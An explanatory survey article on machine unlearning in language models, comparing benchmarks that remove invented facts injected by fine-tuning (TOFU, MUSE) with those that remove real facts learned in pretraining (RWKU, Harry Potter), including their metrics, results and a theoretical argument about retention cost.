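# Invented facts added by fine-tuning and real facts learned in pretraining as targets for language model unlearning

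## The two kinds of unlearning target

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Early work dealt with classifiers, while more recent work deals with large language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on unlearning in these models published since 2021. Researchers test unlearning methods on two kinds of target. Some invent people, fine-tune a model on facts about them, and then try to remove those facts. Others try to remove knowledge of real people or other real facts that the model learned in pretraining.

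During pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a further, far shorter round of training on a small set of chosen texts, such as a few thousand questions with their answers. In both stages, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training text more probable. Facts learned in pretraining are the model's pretrained knowledge, while facts added later by fine-tuning, whether true or made up, are injected knowledge. Researchers in this field usually say, loosely, that a model "knows" a fact when it answers questions about the fact correctly.

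Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act contain a right to have personal data deleted, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take that right to cover information in training samples. Copyright holders object that models can reproduce text from books such as the Harry Potter novels. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone past a bottleneck in making a biological weapon, regardless of which documents the model learned it from.

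A test of unlearning usually starts by dividing the data into a forget set, whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, whose knowledge it should keep. The model just before unlearning is called the target model. Ideally, unlearning would make it behave as if the forget set had never been in the training data. In principle, researchers can build a model like that by repeating the training without the forget set, and this retrained reference model is the standard that unlearning should match. Retraining a large pretrained model is not feasible, because it costs too much and outsiders seldom have the data. Researchers then use the working goal given by Qiu and colleagues, which is that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else.

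### Methods and measures

Most unlearning methods are themselves short rounds of fine-tuning. Gradient ascent is the plainest. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes the correct answers less probable. Nothing in the method tells it when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon breaks down and produces gibberish. Gradient difference adds a counterweight by training normally on retain-set examples at the same time. KL-regularised ascent uses another counterweight, a penalty that grows as the model's next-token predictions on retain-set text drift away from those of the target model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

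Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' own fix for gradient ascent. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the target model gave it. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive constant that the experimenter sets. Differentiating this expression gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β set to 1, the multiplier is about 0.18 once an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the probability falls. NPO damages the model much more slowly than gradient ascent because its updates shrink on answers that the model has already made unlikely.

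RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its output. It trains a few layers so that the activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random direction. Training on refusals is a cruder method that fine-tunes the model on forget-set questions, each paired with a reply such as "I do not know the answer". Papers also call this method IDK, rejection tuning or, confusingly, preference optimisation.

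Studies often use two measures, answer probability and ROUGE-L recall. Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer given the question, raised to the power 1/*n* for an answer of *n* tokens so that long answers do not score low just because of their length. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both the model's answer and the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, divided by the length of the reference answer. Researchers use this overlap in wording as a stand-in for accuracy, though a fairly loose one.

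### One invented author and one real one

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark from biographies of 200 invented authors. They gave the language model GPT-4 a set of attributes for each author, such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations, and had it write 20 questions with answers about that author. One question is about the genre of an author named Carmen Montenegro, and the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

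Models learn about invented authors such as Montenegro through fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, for five passes over the questions and answers, and its ROUGE score on them rose from 0.364 to 0.985. The model started well above zero, even though it had never been trained on these authors, because ROUGE gives credit for words that match the reference answer. If the model wrongly answers that Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance, but otherwise uses the same words as the reference, it matches eight of the reference's ten words and scores 0.8. A model can therefore score well above zero without getting any of the facts right, both before fine-tuning and after unlearning.

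Suppose that Montenegro is in the forget set, which in TOFU contains 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The experimenter takes the fine-tuned model as the target model and runs a method such as gradient ascent on her 20 questions and answers, along with those for the other authors in the set. The model learned about her from these same texts. To score the removal, the experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on the remaining invented authors only, which takes little compute and provides a retrained reference model for the fine-tuning stage. Maini and colleagues then compare, in both models, how probable a set of wrong answers is relative to a paraphrase of the right one, and use a statistical test to check whether the two models differ. They also use questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts to measure how much else the procedure damaged.

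Real facts learned in pretraining don't have to be added by fine-tuning before they can be unlearned. RWKU, a benchmark by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), targets facts about 200 famous people, including Stephen King. Facts about him appear in an unknown number of pretraining documents, in all sorts of wordings. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia passages about each person and kept those that the open model LLaMA3 8B already answered correctly. The questions about King cover the pseudonym under which he has published (Richard Bachman) and, in fill-in-the-blank form, his debut novel (*Carrie*). Other questions test whether the model keeps related facts that it should not forget. After unlearning, it should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

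The experimenter has no forget set in the strict sense, because nobody can find every pretraining document that contributed to what the model knows about King. Jin and colleagues instead prompt the model to write short texts about each person and apply the unlearning methods to those texts. They also have no retrained reference model, so they compare the model's performance before and after unlearning. The results below are on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 100 people, each unlearned separately from LLaMA3-Instruct (8B).

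| ROUGE-L recall | Direct questions about the person | Fill-in-the-blank items about the person | Direct questions about neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Training on refusals | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 |

Training on refusals does best on direct questions and barely lowers the score on fill-in-the-blank items. A model that has learned to decline questions about King can still complete a sentence about him, so the knowledge is mostly hidden rather than removed. The figures also depend on which weights are trained. These runs updated all of the model's weights. With LoRA, which trains small added low-rank matrices instead, NPO lowered the score on direct questions only to 64.3.

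### Two differences at once

Comparing a TOFU result with an RWKU result does not isolate the difference between injected and pretrained knowledge, because the targets also differ in whether they are real. Montenegro, in TOFU, is an invented person the model learned about in fine-tuning, while King, in RWKU, is a real person it learned about in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues treat whether a target is real and when the model learned about it as separate dimensions of a benchmark, which gives four combinations.

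| | Learned in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | TOFU: 200 made-up authors | Made-up facts that researchers plant in a pretraining corpus |
| Real content | MUSE: existing copyrighted text, with fine-tuning on it before removal | RWKU: 200 famous people |

"Invented" here means invented for the test, so Harry Potter counts as real content because the books exist and models have been trained on them. Of the 18 benchmarks in the survey by Qiu and colleagues, three inject only invented content by fine-tuning, five inject only real content by fine-tuning, three inject a mix of the two by fine-tuning, and seven use real content without any fine-tuning. None uses invented content learned in pretraining, because that requires a researcher to control the pretraining itself. Real content injected by fine-tuning can overlap with what the model already learned.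 A model fine-tuned on a famous book, for example, has probably been trained on much of it before, which makes the target partly injected and partly pretrained.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) divides benchmarks by procedure alone, separating "fine-tuning-then-unlearning", with TOFU and MUSE as examples, from "direct unlearning", with RWKU and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP as examples. This puts TOFU's invented authors and MUSE's real books in the same class.

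Even if a comparison held content fixed, the two kinds of target would still tend to differ in at least five other ways.

- Number of exposures. Llama-2-7B saw each answer about Montenegro five times. Nobody has counted King's appearances in a pretraining corpus, and Jin and colleagues picked their 200 people for popularity. They also found that the models they checked had memorised passages about these people better than passages from little-read Wikipedia pages.
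- Variety of wording. The fine-tuning data state a fact about Montenegro in one or two fixed sentences, and the test may well use the same question. The web states King's facts in thousands of ways, so lowering the probability of one sentence may leave the others standing.
- Links to other facts. Montenegro's books connect to little outside her own 20 answers. King's connect to films, actors, other novelists and the state of Maine. The contrast is one of degree, though: when Maini and colleagues removed invented authors, performance on questions about real authors fell too.
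- Accuracy before unlearning. The TOFU model starts from near-perfect recall of its targets, at 0.985, whereas LLaMA3-Instruct starts from 76.4 out of 100 on the direct questions in RWKU. The same absolute drop means different things from these two starting points.
- The text that the unlearning method works on. For Montenegro it is the exact training text, for King a substitute. The choice of substitute matters: gradient ascent on text that the model itself had written and gradient ascent on Wikipedia text removed about the same amount in Jin and colleagues' runs (overall scores of 41.9 and 41.4), but neighbouring facts survived much better with the former (79.0 against 68.1).

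Some of these differences follow from deliberate choices by Maini and colleagues. They call the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge a limitation "by design", accepted in return for control over what the model has seen. They also doubt that celebrities are the right test. In their view, the person likely to ask for removal is a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they meant the invented authors to imitate that person. If they are right, King may be a poor model of a typical privacy request, for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Removing injected knowledge is also a practical concern. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) describes companies that customise a model with proprietary data and later need to remove some of it. For them, a benchmark like TOFU is close to the real task.

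*PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tests pretrained knowledge separately because the difficulty of removing it "may differ significantly". *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which also studies such models, argues that injected facts are relatively isolated and that most unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse. Benchmarks that inject their targets may therefore overstate how well these methods work on real facts. This criticism applies to much of the literature. Qiu and colleagues list 31 later studies that used TOFU, which injects invented facts, and three that used RWKU, which targets real ones.

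Injected knowledge may be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, but only in relative terms, since none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried on TOFU produced a model that had both forgotten its targets and stayed useful. The reason for any gap matters as much as whether one exists. If few exposures or uniform wording explain it, benchmark builders can narrow it by teaching invented facts more thoroughly before trying to remove them. If the cause is the stage of training, improving the fictional authors in the benchmark will not help, and a published success on TOFU is evidence about little more than undoing a recent fine-tuning run.

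## How benchmarks of each kind are built and what they can measure

Maini and colleagues built TOFU to know exactly which facts a model had learned about the unlearning targets. When they first asked GPT-4 for 50 made-up authors without further guidance, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and the book titles were full of words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These patterns come from GPT-4's pretraining, and a model with similar pretraining could use them to guess answers it had never learned. For the final 200 authors, Maini and colleagues set each person's attributes in advance and took words for the book titles from a public dataset of real books.

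The dataset has 4,000 question-answer pairs. The three forget sets hold 1%, 5% and 10% of them (40, 200 and 400 questions about 2, 10 and 20 authors), and each has its own retrained reference model. Maini and colleagues limit an unlearning method's computation to an amount proportional to the size of the forget set, so a method can draw only as many retain-set examples as there are examples to forget. A developer who receives a request about one person would face a similar limit.

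### Forget quality

TOFU measures removal with forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each question in the forget set. GPT-4 paraphrases the correct answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable, and writes five wrong answers on the same template. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase gives her primary literary genre as Historical Fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives it as Romance. The truth ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the five wrong answers divided by the length-adjusted probability of the paraphrase. If the target model gives the wrong answers an average of 0.2 and the paraphrase 0.5, its truth ratio is 0.4, so it clearly favours the right answer. A model not trained on any text about Montenegro might give 0.27 and 0.3, for a ratio of 0.9.

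One ratio is weak evidence, since a model that never learned the facts will still favour the right answer on some questions by luck. Maini and colleagues therefore use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios across the whole forget set with the reference model's. For any cut-off, some share of each model's ratios falls below it, and the test statistic *D* is the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off. When both models answer the same *n* questions, the paper's formula reduces to a p-value of 2 exp(−*nD*²), capped at 1. Forget quality is this p-value, which is roughly the probability of seeing a gap this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

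Suppose that on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, 30 of the unlearned model's ratios fall below 0.6, only 12 of the reference model's do, and the gap is no larger at any other value. Then *D* is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, and the p-value is about 0.0006, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The removal has failed, because the unlearned model still prefers right answers far more often than the reference model, which never saw them. If further unlearning brings the 30 down to 18, *D* falls to 0.15 and the p-value rises to about 0.81. The test no longer detects a difference between the two models, and TOFU counts that as strong forgetting. A method that pushes the model into preferring wrong answers also produces a gap between the two models' ratios, which the test can detect.

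Maini and colleagues checked the measure on versions of Llama-2-7B that had not undergone unlearning. Each figure below is the p-value from comparing a version with its matching reference model on the forget-set questions.

| Model | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Never fine-tuned | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
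| Random weights | 0.0005 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

In the first row, a model that has learned about the authors gets a very low score, as it should. For comparison, pairs of reference models trained on different splits had p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget-set questions.

The second row shows Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning, which has no information about the invented authors. Maini and colleagues expected it to pass, but its forget quality falls below 0.05 when the forget set has 10 or 20 authors. This is presumably because the reference model was trained on at least 180 similar authors and learned the style of the answers, while the untouched model did not. A low forget quality can therefore have causes other than leftover knowledge.

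The same row shows how strongly the score depends on the number of questions. By the formula, a score of 0.165 on the smallest forget set corresponds to a gap of about 0.25, and 0.003 on the largest corresponds to a gap of about 0.13. The smaller gap gets the worse score because 400 questions make it easier to detect. Forget quality scores on 2 authors and on 20 are therefore not directly comparable, and a pass on the smallest set may only mean that the test had too little data to detect a gap.

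Maini and colleagues also warn that a model reduced to gibberish can score well, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. A model with random weights did not pass when they checked, but some models they trained with gradient ascent came close to the reference model on forget quality after losing most of their usefulness. They therefore report a second score, model utility, which combines answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on three sets of questions about knowledge that the model should keep. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.3, whereas the ordinary average is 0.72.

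The three sets of questions are meant to be progressively less related to the target. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10 invented authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE scores dropped sharply on questions about the remaining invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. However, even the most closely related questions in TOFU resemble the target only in format and subject, and no answer about one invented author depends on a fact about another.

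### The designers' case for invention

Maini and colleagues invented fictional authors as targets so that the model would have no prior knowledge of them and would learn about them from a known set of sentences. Experimenters therefore know exactly which information the model should forget. Using invented targets also keeps the compute needed for reference models low enough that all the experiments ran on two workstation graphics cards. Without a reference model, experimenters could compare the model before and after unlearning but could not measure forget quality.

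TOFU focuses on private individuals rather than celebrities partly because it expects rarely mentioned people to be easier to forget. Former presidents and pop stars appear in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean. For someone who appears only a few times, the paper sees reason for optimism that a developer can remove the facts without harming the model.

TOFU's experimental control has drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. The benchmark gives the experimenter a perfect forget set and a perfect retain set, whereas a developer who receives a real request has to find both, and TOFU doesn't test that step. It also covers only requests to remove everything about a person, not requests to remove a single fact.

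### Removing Harry Potter

A few months before TOFU, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the chat version of Llama-2-7B's knowledge of the Harry Potter series, which it had learned in pretraining. The removal took about one GPU hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining.

"Who's Harry Potter?" reports that gradient ascent did not work well, and illustrates why with a sentence in which Harry introduces himself: "Hello. My name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" next would mostly teach it to misunderstand the phrase "my name is". The paper instead combines two methods to estimate which words a model unfamiliar with the books would have predicted, and trains the model on those words.

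The first way is to train a copy of the model further on the books and see which next tokens become more probable. If *b* is the original model's score for a token and *s* is the copy's, the adjusted score is *b* − α max(0, *s* − *b*), with α set to 5. This lowers the scores of tokens that the extra training favours and leaves the rest unchanged. The second way uses a list, written by GPT-4, of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model is given a passage with the substitutes in place, and its scores for the next tokens are used as *b*. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the model to make the resulting predictions when given the real passage. Afterwards, the model continued the opening "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the park to play basketball.

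"Who's Harry Potter?" defines two familiarity scores to check that the model knew the Harry Potter books before unlearning and had lost them afterwards. For the first score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on random passages and sorted the model's completions into categories. A completion with names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only mentioned wizards unprompted. The second score is based on the total probability that the model gave to book-specific next words across 30 prompts. The first score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and the second from 0.244 to 0.006. Because GPT-4 was an unreliable grader, the researchers also read the final model's completions themselves.

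General abilities held up fairly well. Accuracy fell from 0.440 to 0.414 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 0.663 to 0.657 on WinoGrande, a reasoning test. But Eldan and Russinovich did not test neighbouring knowledge, such as other fantasy novels or J.K. Rowling's life. They accept that their method may erase what the model learned from encyclopedia articles about the series, and assume that a little more fine-tuning would restore it.

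Their experiment also shows the problem of not knowing which pretraining texts contain the target. The unlearned model still mentioned Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and still supplied the insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich suspected that it had learned these from material outside the books, which their forget set did not cover, but they could not check without access to the pretraining data. They published the model so that others could look for more remaining knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model, when questioned in Russian, readily identified Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape as characters from Rowling's novels. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another reply, concludes that removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

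Eldan and Russinovich repeated the experiment on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that had been trained only on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. They call the results on the two models "qualitatively very similar" but print only those for Llama. This weakly suggests that the difference between removing added knowledge and removing pretrained knowledge is not always large. There are no figures to compare, and the scores on Llama were so close to zero that the books could hardly have been easier to remove from Phi-1.5.

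### Famous people

RWKU tests the same kind of target more strictly. Jin and colleagues started from a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 with the most Wikipedia page views. They then removed the questions that LLaMA3 8B could not answer, leaving 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions designed to draw out the facts in less obvious ways.

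The filter ensures only that the model used for filtering already knew the facts. Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 47.4 out of 100 on the direct questions before any unlearning, compared with 76.4 for LLaMA3-Instruct. Anyone who runs RWKU on a new model needs to measure that model's score before unlearning, because otherwise a fact it never knew will look like one it has forgotten.

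To test neighbouring knowledge, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page, kept the popular subjects that GPT-4 judged to be closely related but separate, and wrote another 11,379 questions about them. This is a harder test than TOFU's. For example, the actor who played Jack Torrance is connected to Stephen King by a chain of facts, and the model probably learned about both from some of the same pages. Any method that removes knowledge of King by damaging all related knowledge should score worse on these questions.

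The adversarial questions come in nine forms. Some are in French, German or Spanish, some tell the model to play a historian, some are multiple choice, and some describe the person and ask for the name. After gradient ascent, LLaMA3-Instruct scored 31.6 on direct questions and 46.7 on adversarial ones, although the two scores had been about the same before. Testing with direct questions alone would have made the method look considerably better than it was.

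RWKU has no retrained reference model, and building one would require deciding which documents to leave out, even with the full pretraining corpus and an unlimited budget. A model's knowledge of Stephen King comes from biographies, but also from film reviews, bookshop listings and articles about Maine. Leaving out every page that mentions him would remove facts the model should keep, while leaving out only the biographies would remove too little. For a famous person, there is therefore no single equivalent of TOFU's reference model, which never saw the forget set.

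Later users of RWKU have kept to pretrained knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that produce text by filling in masked words, applies unlearning to publicly released models as they stand, on the grounds that injecting the facts first "would defeat the benchmark's intent". The setups differ in almost everything else, so RWKU scores from two papers can reflect quite different tasks. The masked diffusion study removes one person at a time and averages over ten people, while *RepSelect* (2026) removes ten people in a single run, using 801 passages that come with the benchmark instead of text written by the model itself. The number of people removed together matters a great deal, as Jin and colleagues found when gradient ascent began to wreck LLaMA3-Instruct at 30.

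### Real text with a reference model

A benchmark can use real content and still have a reference model if the model learns the content by fine-tuning. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *MUSE* with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They wanted base models that had not already been trained on the texts. For the news, they used Llama-2-7B and articles collected after August 2023, when the model was already out. For the books, they used ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data do not include them. They then fine-tuned each base model on the forget and retain sets together to make the target model, and on the retain set alone to make the reference model.

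The texts in MUSE are much longer than those in TOFU. The news forget set has about 0.8 million tokens, compared with 0.15 million for all of TOFU by Lee and colleagues' count. The retain set for the books consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the benchmark tests whether a method can remove the novels while keeping general knowledge about them. Eldan and Russinovich had not tested this.

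Lee and colleagues test whether a model reproduces exact wording by giving it the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. They test knowledge by asking questions about the text. They also measure privacy leakage, which is whether an outsider could tell that the forget set had once been in the training data. They do this with an attack that compares how probable the model finds forget-set articles with how probable it finds similar articles that no model in the experiment has seen. The leakage score is the percentage difference between the attack's result on the unlearned model and its result on the reference model. A strongly negative score means that the model still finds the forget-set texts unusually probable, while a strongly positive score means that it finds them unusually improbable, which also reveals that they were removed.

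| News articles | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained reference model | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read and 28.9 on the Harry Potter questions. Some of that is credit for matching common words and some comes from sensible guessing, and the fan wiki will have helped with the books. The right score after unlearning is therefore around 30, and a method that reaches zero has gone too far. Gradient ascent reaches zero because the model no longer answers anything. Gradient difference scores 31.0, almost exactly on target, and would look like a success on this measure alone. But it also halves the model's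 score on the retain set and makes the model assign conspicuously low probability to the forget-set articles.

Lee and colleagues also ran a version of the Harry Potter method. On the books, it cut the score for exact wording from 99.8 to 18.0 but lowered the score for knowledge only from 59.4 to 55.7. Eldan and Russinovich had reported near-total success on pretrained knowledge of the same books, but the two methods differ, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that injected knowledge is harder to remove. The version in MUSE adjusts the model's predictions as it answers and doesn't use GPT-4's dictionary of substitutes. Eldan and Russinovich had tried leaving out the dictionary and found the result "completely ineffective" on basic questions such as who Harry's best friends are.

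### Models that take images

Most benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text have followed TOFU's design. Chew and colleagues compare eight multimodal benchmarks with their own, GEMMU. Six of the eight teach the model its targets by fine-tuning. The targets are invented in five of these (CLEAR, FIUBench, MLLMU-Bench, PEBench and UMU-Bench), usually people with a generated face and a made-up profile, and real in the sixth, OFFSIDE. The other two, MMUBench and PULSE, are listed as testing pretrained knowledge, with 20 real targets each, compared with 139 in GEMMU.

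MLLMU-Bench has been used to test the unlearning of both invented and real facts. As *PULSE* describes it, the benchmark has 500 fictional people, each with one picture and ten questions, half of which come with the picture. It also includes 153 real celebrities, but only to check that the model keeps its general knowledge after forgetting the fictional people. *PULSE* uses some of those celebrities as unlearning targets. It tested the image-and-text model LLaVA-v1.5-13B on all 153 and kept the 45 that the model knew well, 20 to forget and 25 to retain. Having to drop people the model doesn't know well, here more than two thirds of the candidates, helps to explain why benchmarks of pretrained knowledge tend to be small. With fictional people, an experimenter can add as many as the model can hold.

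### What the scores can measure

Scores on injected facts are easier to interpret because they can be compared with the score of a reference model that never saw those facts. RWKU, which tests real facts learned in pretraining, has no such reference. On its direct questions about the person to be forgotten, NPO lowered LLaMA3-Instruct's score to 21.0. That could reflect leftover knowledge, or it could be what a model with no knowledge of the person would get from word overlap and guesswork. The reference models in MUSE scored higher than 21.0 on texts they had never read. The questions in the two benchmarks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but the MUSE result shows that a score of 21.0 need not mean that any knowledge remains. RWKU can be used to rank methods and check whether a score went down, but not to determine when a method should have stopped.

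But the fixed point applies only to the last stage of training. A perfect forget quality on TOFU means that the model resembles one that skipped part of a short fine-tuning run. It doesn't measure how well a method works on a target like King. RWKU contains such targets but has no control over them, so if King turns out to be harder to remove than another author, nobody can tell why.

Other weaknesses don't depend on where the knowledge came from, and benchmark builders could fix them in either design. TOFU's original tests include no adversarial questions, but such questions could be written about its invented authors, such as Montenegro. According to Chew and colleagues, none of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks fully separates the examples used for unlearning from those used for testing, which lets a method score well by suppressing particular questions. This problem affects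 both PULSE and MMUBench, which have real targets, and the benchmarks with invented ones.

Neither kind of benchmark can establish from a model's answers alone that the knowledge is gone. The best result on RWKU's direct questions came from what Jin and colleagues call in-context unlearning, which leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt telling it to behave as if it had forgotten the person. LLaMA3-Instruct's score fell from 76.4 to 1.9, lower than with any method that altered its weights. Maini and colleagues left this approach out of TOFU because it is prompt-writing that gives the person no real privacy. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the instruction, and the model will answer as before.

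## The theoretical argument that injected facts can be removed at no cost

Chew and colleagues give a mathematical argument (Proposition 1) that pretrained facts should be harder to remove than injected ones. The argument concerns retention cost, the amount of other knowledge a model loses when it forgets the target.

A model's weights can be written as one long list of numbers, θ. The target score measures how well the model with weights θ knows the facts to be removed, and the held-out score measures how well it knows the facts to be kept. The average log-probability of the correct answers could serve as either score. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is at or below a threshold τ. The pretrained model has weights θ0, and the retention cost of an unlearned model is the amount by which its held-out score falls below the pretrained model's.

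Part I of the proposition covers injected facts. Suppose fine-tuning on facts about Carmen Montenegro moved the weights from θ0 to θ0 + Δ. Pretraining included nothing about her, so the pretrained model's target score is already below the threshold. Subtracting Δ returns the weights to θ0, which removes the injected facts, and the retention cost at θ0 is zero by definition.

### The lower bound for pretrained facts

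Part II deals with facts the model already knows at θ0, such as those about Stephen King. The model's target score at θ0 exceeds the threshold by some γ, so the weights have to change from θ0 by some δ. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about what happens near θ0.

- The target score changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance that the weights move.
- At θ0, the held-out score rises at a rate of at most ε0 per unit of distance, whatever the direction. A small ε0 means that the pretrained model is already close to its best on the facts to be kept.
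- A straight-line forecast from the slope at θ0 overestimates the held-out score by at least (μ/2)*d*² after a move of length *d*. This holds in every direction, and a larger μ means a steeper penalty. Chew and colleagues use this assumption to express entanglement, the idea that pretrained facts are bound up with other useful knowledge.

They also require ε0 to be smaller than μγ/(2*K*). The retention cost is then at least μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε0γ/*K*, which is positive.

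The proof has three steps. First, the target score must fall by γ and can fall by at most *K* per unit of distance, so the weights must move at least γ/*K*. Second, a move of length *d* improves the held-out score by at most ε0*d* and incurs a penalty of at least (μ/2)*d*², so the cost is at least *d*(μ*d*/2 − ε0). Third, at the shortest permitted move, *d* = γ/*K*, the term in brackets equals μγ/(2*K*) − ε0, which is positive under the extra condition. Longer moves raise this minimum cost, so substituting *d* = γ/*K* gives the bound.

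If *K* = 10, μ = 4, γ = 2 and ε0 = 0.1, the condition holds because μγ/(2*K*) is 0.4. The weights must move at least 0.2, which brings a penalty of 0.08 and an improvement of at most 0.02, so the model's held-out score falls by at least 0.06. Doubling the required forgetting to γ = 4 raises this bound to 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28, more than four times as much. But if γ stays at 2 and *K* is 40, a move of 0.05 may be enough, and the bound is zero because the penalty and the possible improvement are both 0.005. Chew and colleagues give no values of these constants for a real model, so the argument predicts some loss of held-out score but not whether it would be large enough to notice.

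### Is there a penalty in every direction?

Chew and colleagues call the third assumption strong and describe their bound as conditional. Taken literally, the assumption is false for an ordinary language model. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between these scores affect the probabilities. Adding the same numbers to every token's last-layer weights therefore changes the weights without changing any prediction or the held-out score.

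This counterexample by itself does little to weaken the argument, since a change that alters no predictions doesn't remove King either. The argument could still work with a weaker assumption, that every change which removes King also damages something else, but this assumption is close to the conclusion. Part II puts the intuition about entanglement into a formula without providing independent evidence for it.

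Other theoretical work starts from the opposite assumption. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) assumes that some tokens in the forget set are specific to the target, and that a model can stop predicting them while remaining at its best on the retain set. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) adjusts each forgetting step so that it is at right angles to the gradients for the retain set. To a first approximation, this prevents damage, but it would not avoid a quadratic penalty like the one in Part II. Experiments are needed to determine whether a harmless direction exists.

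In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied entanglement while holding the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six models of 254 million parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia. In each model, they set aside a small group of weights for biology and let biology articles update only those weights for a chosen share of the training, which ranged from none to all across the six models. They confirmed from the models' internal activations that biology became more separate from other subjects as this share increased.

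They then unlearned biology from all six. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most disentangled ones under two methods, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. Under a third method it lost only 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars. All six models had learned biology in pretraining, so learning something in pretraining doesn't determine how much other knowledge is lost when it is removed. The special training may have changed other properties too, and a whole subject is a much larger target than one novelist. Even so, the experiment supports the idea that entanglement increases the loss, and it is evidence against treating all pretrained knowledge as entangled.

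Chew and colleagues' own benchmark also casts doubt on the second assumption, that the pretrained model is near its best on what it should keep. One method they tested, SCRUB, trains a model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. On real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average across six forget-set test scores from 73.0 to 16.4, while the average of the matching retain-set scores rose from 71.5 to 75.4. Those tests use new questions about concepts that were in the retain-set training, so damage to other knowledge may have gone unmeasured. But the higher retain-set scores show that the pretrained model had room to improve on those concepts.

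### What returning to the pretrained model leaves out

Part I has a different weakness because it measures cost against θ0, which contains none of the injected facts. Losing an injected fact that the model should keep therefore adds nothing to the cost. In TOFU, removing 20 of the 200 authors is supposed to leave the other 180 intact, but subtracting Δ removes all 200, and the cost under the proposition is still zero.

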